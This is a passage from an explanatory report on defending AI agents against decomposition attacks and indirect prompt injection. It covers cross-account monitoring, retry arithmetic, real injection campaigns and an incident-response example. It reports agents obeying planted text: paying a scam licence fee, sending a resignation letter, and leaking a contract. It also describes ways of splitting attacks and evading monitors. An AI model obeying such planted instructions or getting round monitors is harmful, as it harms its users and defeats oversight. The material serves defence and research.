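Multiplying by *q* makes a rise from 10% to 90% count 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. On the biology questions, the leak averaged 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.43 with an automated jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 alarms per attack with the model and 1.15 with the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, the same model's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks must become less useful to honest users.

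An attacker can also do the harmful part on a different model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had Claude 3 Opus write sound code for programming problems, then had a weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, add a chosen security hole, so Claude's transcripts contained only ordinary programming. GPT-4 judged that the pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%.

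The same approach works on longer agent tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, split into six steps on average. No single step contains both the ability and the details that make the task harmful.

An attacker's request can be word for word the same as a customer's and differ only in what the person does with the answer, so a better filter for single messages can't solve this problem.

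### Looking for patterns across accounts

Batch-level monitoring tries to recover some of the missing context. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a vector and matches it to groups of similar earlier conversations from any account.
3. If the request scores high, or a group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, the system selects the most suspicious ones.
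4. A language model reads the selection together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

The system compares each request with summaries of the groups rather than with every earlier conversation, so about 99% of requests take almost no longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers tested it against an attack in which a weak supervising model gave GPT-5.2 workers pieces of a hacking exercise and described each piece as routine engineering. The supervisor solved none of the harder exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40% with the workers' help. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across separate conversations.

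With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt about 15,000 of them. Attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the new monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

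Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and groups. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups and delay its review. In response, the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreakers, who tended to reuse variants of the same prompt after switching accounts.

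A more careful attacker leaves the service less to match. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers whose accounts the service can't link to each other, on a service where honest customers request the same pieces of code. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece. They may belong to three strangers doing their own work, or to one person who will combine the answers. The service sees identical traffic in both cases, so no analysis of that traffic can distinguish the two.

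Sun and colleagues worked out the best that any defender could do in this position, even one that knew exactly what each request was for. Let *D* be the smallest number of harmless requests it would have to block, on average, to stop every attack, and *B* the number it is willing to block. If attackers get one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

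1 − *B* / *D*

In their data, *D* was 1,998 of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A defender willing to block 1% of harmless requests would therefore still face an attack success rate of about 94%. The researchers also tested working defences. One of these, adapted from Brown and colleagues' monitor, stopped no attacks at a threshold that kept false positives within the researchers' limits.

The two studies are compatible because their test conditions differed. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the pieces of an attack resembled one another and the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and browsing. Sun and colleagues deliberately included honest customers with the same needs as the attacker. Their tasks and traffic were synthetic, so the results show what a careful attacker could achieve, not how many attackers take such care.

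Better evidence about users' identities would help the defender. If honest customers kept using recognisable accounts while attackers always used new ones, the ideal defender could stop every attack that uses only one attempt by blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. Identity checks, payment and account reputation can provide this evidence, but they also reduce privacy and keep some honest people out.

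### Retries, bans, bounties and retraining

Even this advantage shrinks if attackers can try again. Suppose a task needs *n* pieces and each request for a piece gets through with probability *r*. With *R* independent attempts at each piece, the attacker completes the task with probability

[1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*]^*n*

If an attack is split into six pieces and each request has a 50% chance of getting through, the chance that all six get through is 1.6% with one attempt per piece and 83% with five. In a test that Sun and colleagues set up to favour the defence, a simple text classifier limited attacks to about 9% success on the first attempt, but a single retry raised this to 99%. An automated attacker that learned only whether each request got through reached 99%, compared with 47% for one that never changed its approach. A per-account limit on retries therefore achieves little if new accounts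 are free.

Account bans have the same weakness, but they can make a long automated search harder. After its own automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took 660,000 queries, UK AISI recommended batch-level monitoring, with account bans as one example. If a service blocked half of those queries and closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which would be a serious obstacle if each one required a different payment card.

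Banning accounts is better suited to jailbreaks than to indirect prompt injection. When a stranger's email makes an assistant misbehave, the suspicious actions come from the user's account, so an automatic ban would lock out the victim.

Bug bounties bring in attackers with methods the developer may not have considered, but the developer still has to fix the flaws they find. A bounty that produces few reports is weak evidence of safety, as with Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

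A developer can add each discovered attack to the model's training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes an injection, runs it in a simulator, and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders, which gives its attacker an advantage over them.

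One attack it found was a planted email that directed the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

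Retraining also works better against particular attack texts than against a method for producing them. UK AISI warns that developers can't remove the threat from its automated attack with a single patch, because the attack is a general search algorithm.

### Demonstrations, attempts and losses in 2026

News reports often describe researchers' demonstrations, hostile text on live websites and actual thefts in similar terms, although the three are very different kinds of evidence of danger.

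In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. One of them, Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This was an ordinary software bug, and training Claude to resist prompt injection would not have fixed it, because the attack didn't depend on persuading the model.

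Attackers have also planted injections on real websites. In early July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. Zscaler's original investigation, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python package. In hidden text, the attackers told visiting agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page, using no real money, on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit. The agent made the payment with four of the 26 models tested.

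The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that described the copy as the official site. Two of the 26 models treated the copy as the official site in some tests. None did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that these campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system generated the entry's summary, and Zscaler's investigation doesn't support that claim. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

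In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. The tools are evidence of intent, but not that any attack has succeeded.

The Zscaler investigation and the two large web scans described below don't document anyone losing money or data because an agent obeyed planted text. Such losses may have gone unreported, since victims may not know why a payment left their account and companies may prefer not to publish the cause.

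### Why detection counts are not success rates

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases common in injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Across the archive and two other sources, they found 31,206 matches, but only 15,387 were instructions to a machine. Many of the rest came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

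About 8,900 of the confirmed instructions were meant to disrupt an AI system, for example by telling it to return random numbers, and about 4,100 were meant to stop systems from reusing a site's content. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Site owners had written most of the confirmed instructions, often apparently to interfere with programs that collect their pages. A web archive had copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection, so a new detection isn't necessarily a new attack.

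The number of successful attacks through a page depends on three other quantities:

successful attacks = agent visits × share of visits in which the agent obeys × share of those in which the action takes effect

The number of hostile pages does not measure how often agents visit them, how many users they affect or how much harm they do. A single page at the top of the search results could affect many users and do more harm than a thousand pages that no agent visits.

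Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models followed injected instructions in a narrow setting. Thirteen models summarised 100 pages containing injections, each in four formats, and followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models given plain text, which removes clues that the instruction was hidden. The models had no tools, so following the instruction usually meant writing something odd in a summary. The researchers warn against treating the results as the rate at which real agents are compromised.

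Interpreting a trend in detections requires knowing how many there were and what kind they were. Google scanned several versions of the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, and a rise from 25 to 33 would also be 32%. Google found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and simple experiments, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

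Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's findings and a similar investigation by the security company Forcepoint. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, has also published injections from its own monitoring data. Its article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the quoted commands, and a keyword scan could mistake that notice for an injection.

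Scans can also miss attacks. An archive of public pages doesn't include private inboxes or most social media, and a hostile site can show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

In its December 2025 article on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects repeated testing and retraining to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to take whatever action their email requires.

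In a June 2026 talk, Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, but the talk was not an official OWASP statement. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

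Fogel recommends limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds, using live monitoring, automatic shutdown, short-lived credentials and records that trace each action to its source. He also discusses Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, all of which the inbox assistant has. Meta's "Rule of Two" would allow an agent no more than two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel considers this helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two. He also warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made an attack easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

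David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. According to a summary by Particle News, the centre advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of injections.

These are judgments about current language models, and they don't rule out a future design that works. All three lead to much the same practical advice for anyone running an agent today, which is to restrict the agent's access and prepare for an injection to succeed.

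### When the contract leaves the inbox

Suppose the email assistant obeys the stranger and sends out the signed contract. The user may not notice, because her summary looks normal. But the company that runs the assistant gets an alert, because four customers' assistants have sent attachments to the same unfamiliar address within an hour. None of the four emails was alarming on its own, since people often send documents to new contacts.

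The company first suspends the assistant's permission to send mail outside each customer's organisation. It then revokes the access tokens the four assistants use to reach their mailboxes, and preserves the logs. It blocks the stranger's address but leaves the customers' own accounts open, and searches its records for accounts the stranger might have used to practise the attack. Investigators find the hostile email in nine other inboxes and remove it before the assistants for those inboxes read it.

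They also check each assistant's stored memories. In one, they find and delete a new rule to send copies of all contracts to the stranger's address.

The company can't recall the contract, but it tells the user exactly what left her mailbox, when, and to which address, so she can warn her client and her solicitor.

Engineers then replay the email against a copy of the system. They find that the rule on recipients had accepted any address that appeared in the user's mail, including one the stranger had supplied. They change it to accept only addresses that the user typed or had already saved as contacts, and add these cases to the test set:

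| New test case | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The original email | Whether the repair stops the known attack |
| The same request in an attachment or a calendar invitation | Whether the repair covers other channels |
| The request split between two emails | Whether the system connects the parts |
| An instruction to remember the address for later | Whether the attack can survive in memory |
| A stranger's address that the assistant has added to the contacts | Whether an attacker can get round the new rule |
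| The user's own request to send the contract to her solicitor | Whether legitimate work still succeeds |

A test fails if the mail program sends the contract to an address the user didn't choose, whatever the assistant writes in its summary. The last case fails if the solicitor doesn't receive the contract. The engineers keep some variants out of the model's training to check later whether it has learned more than the wording of one email. Before restoring permission to send mail, they have attackers who know about the new rule try to break the repaired system.
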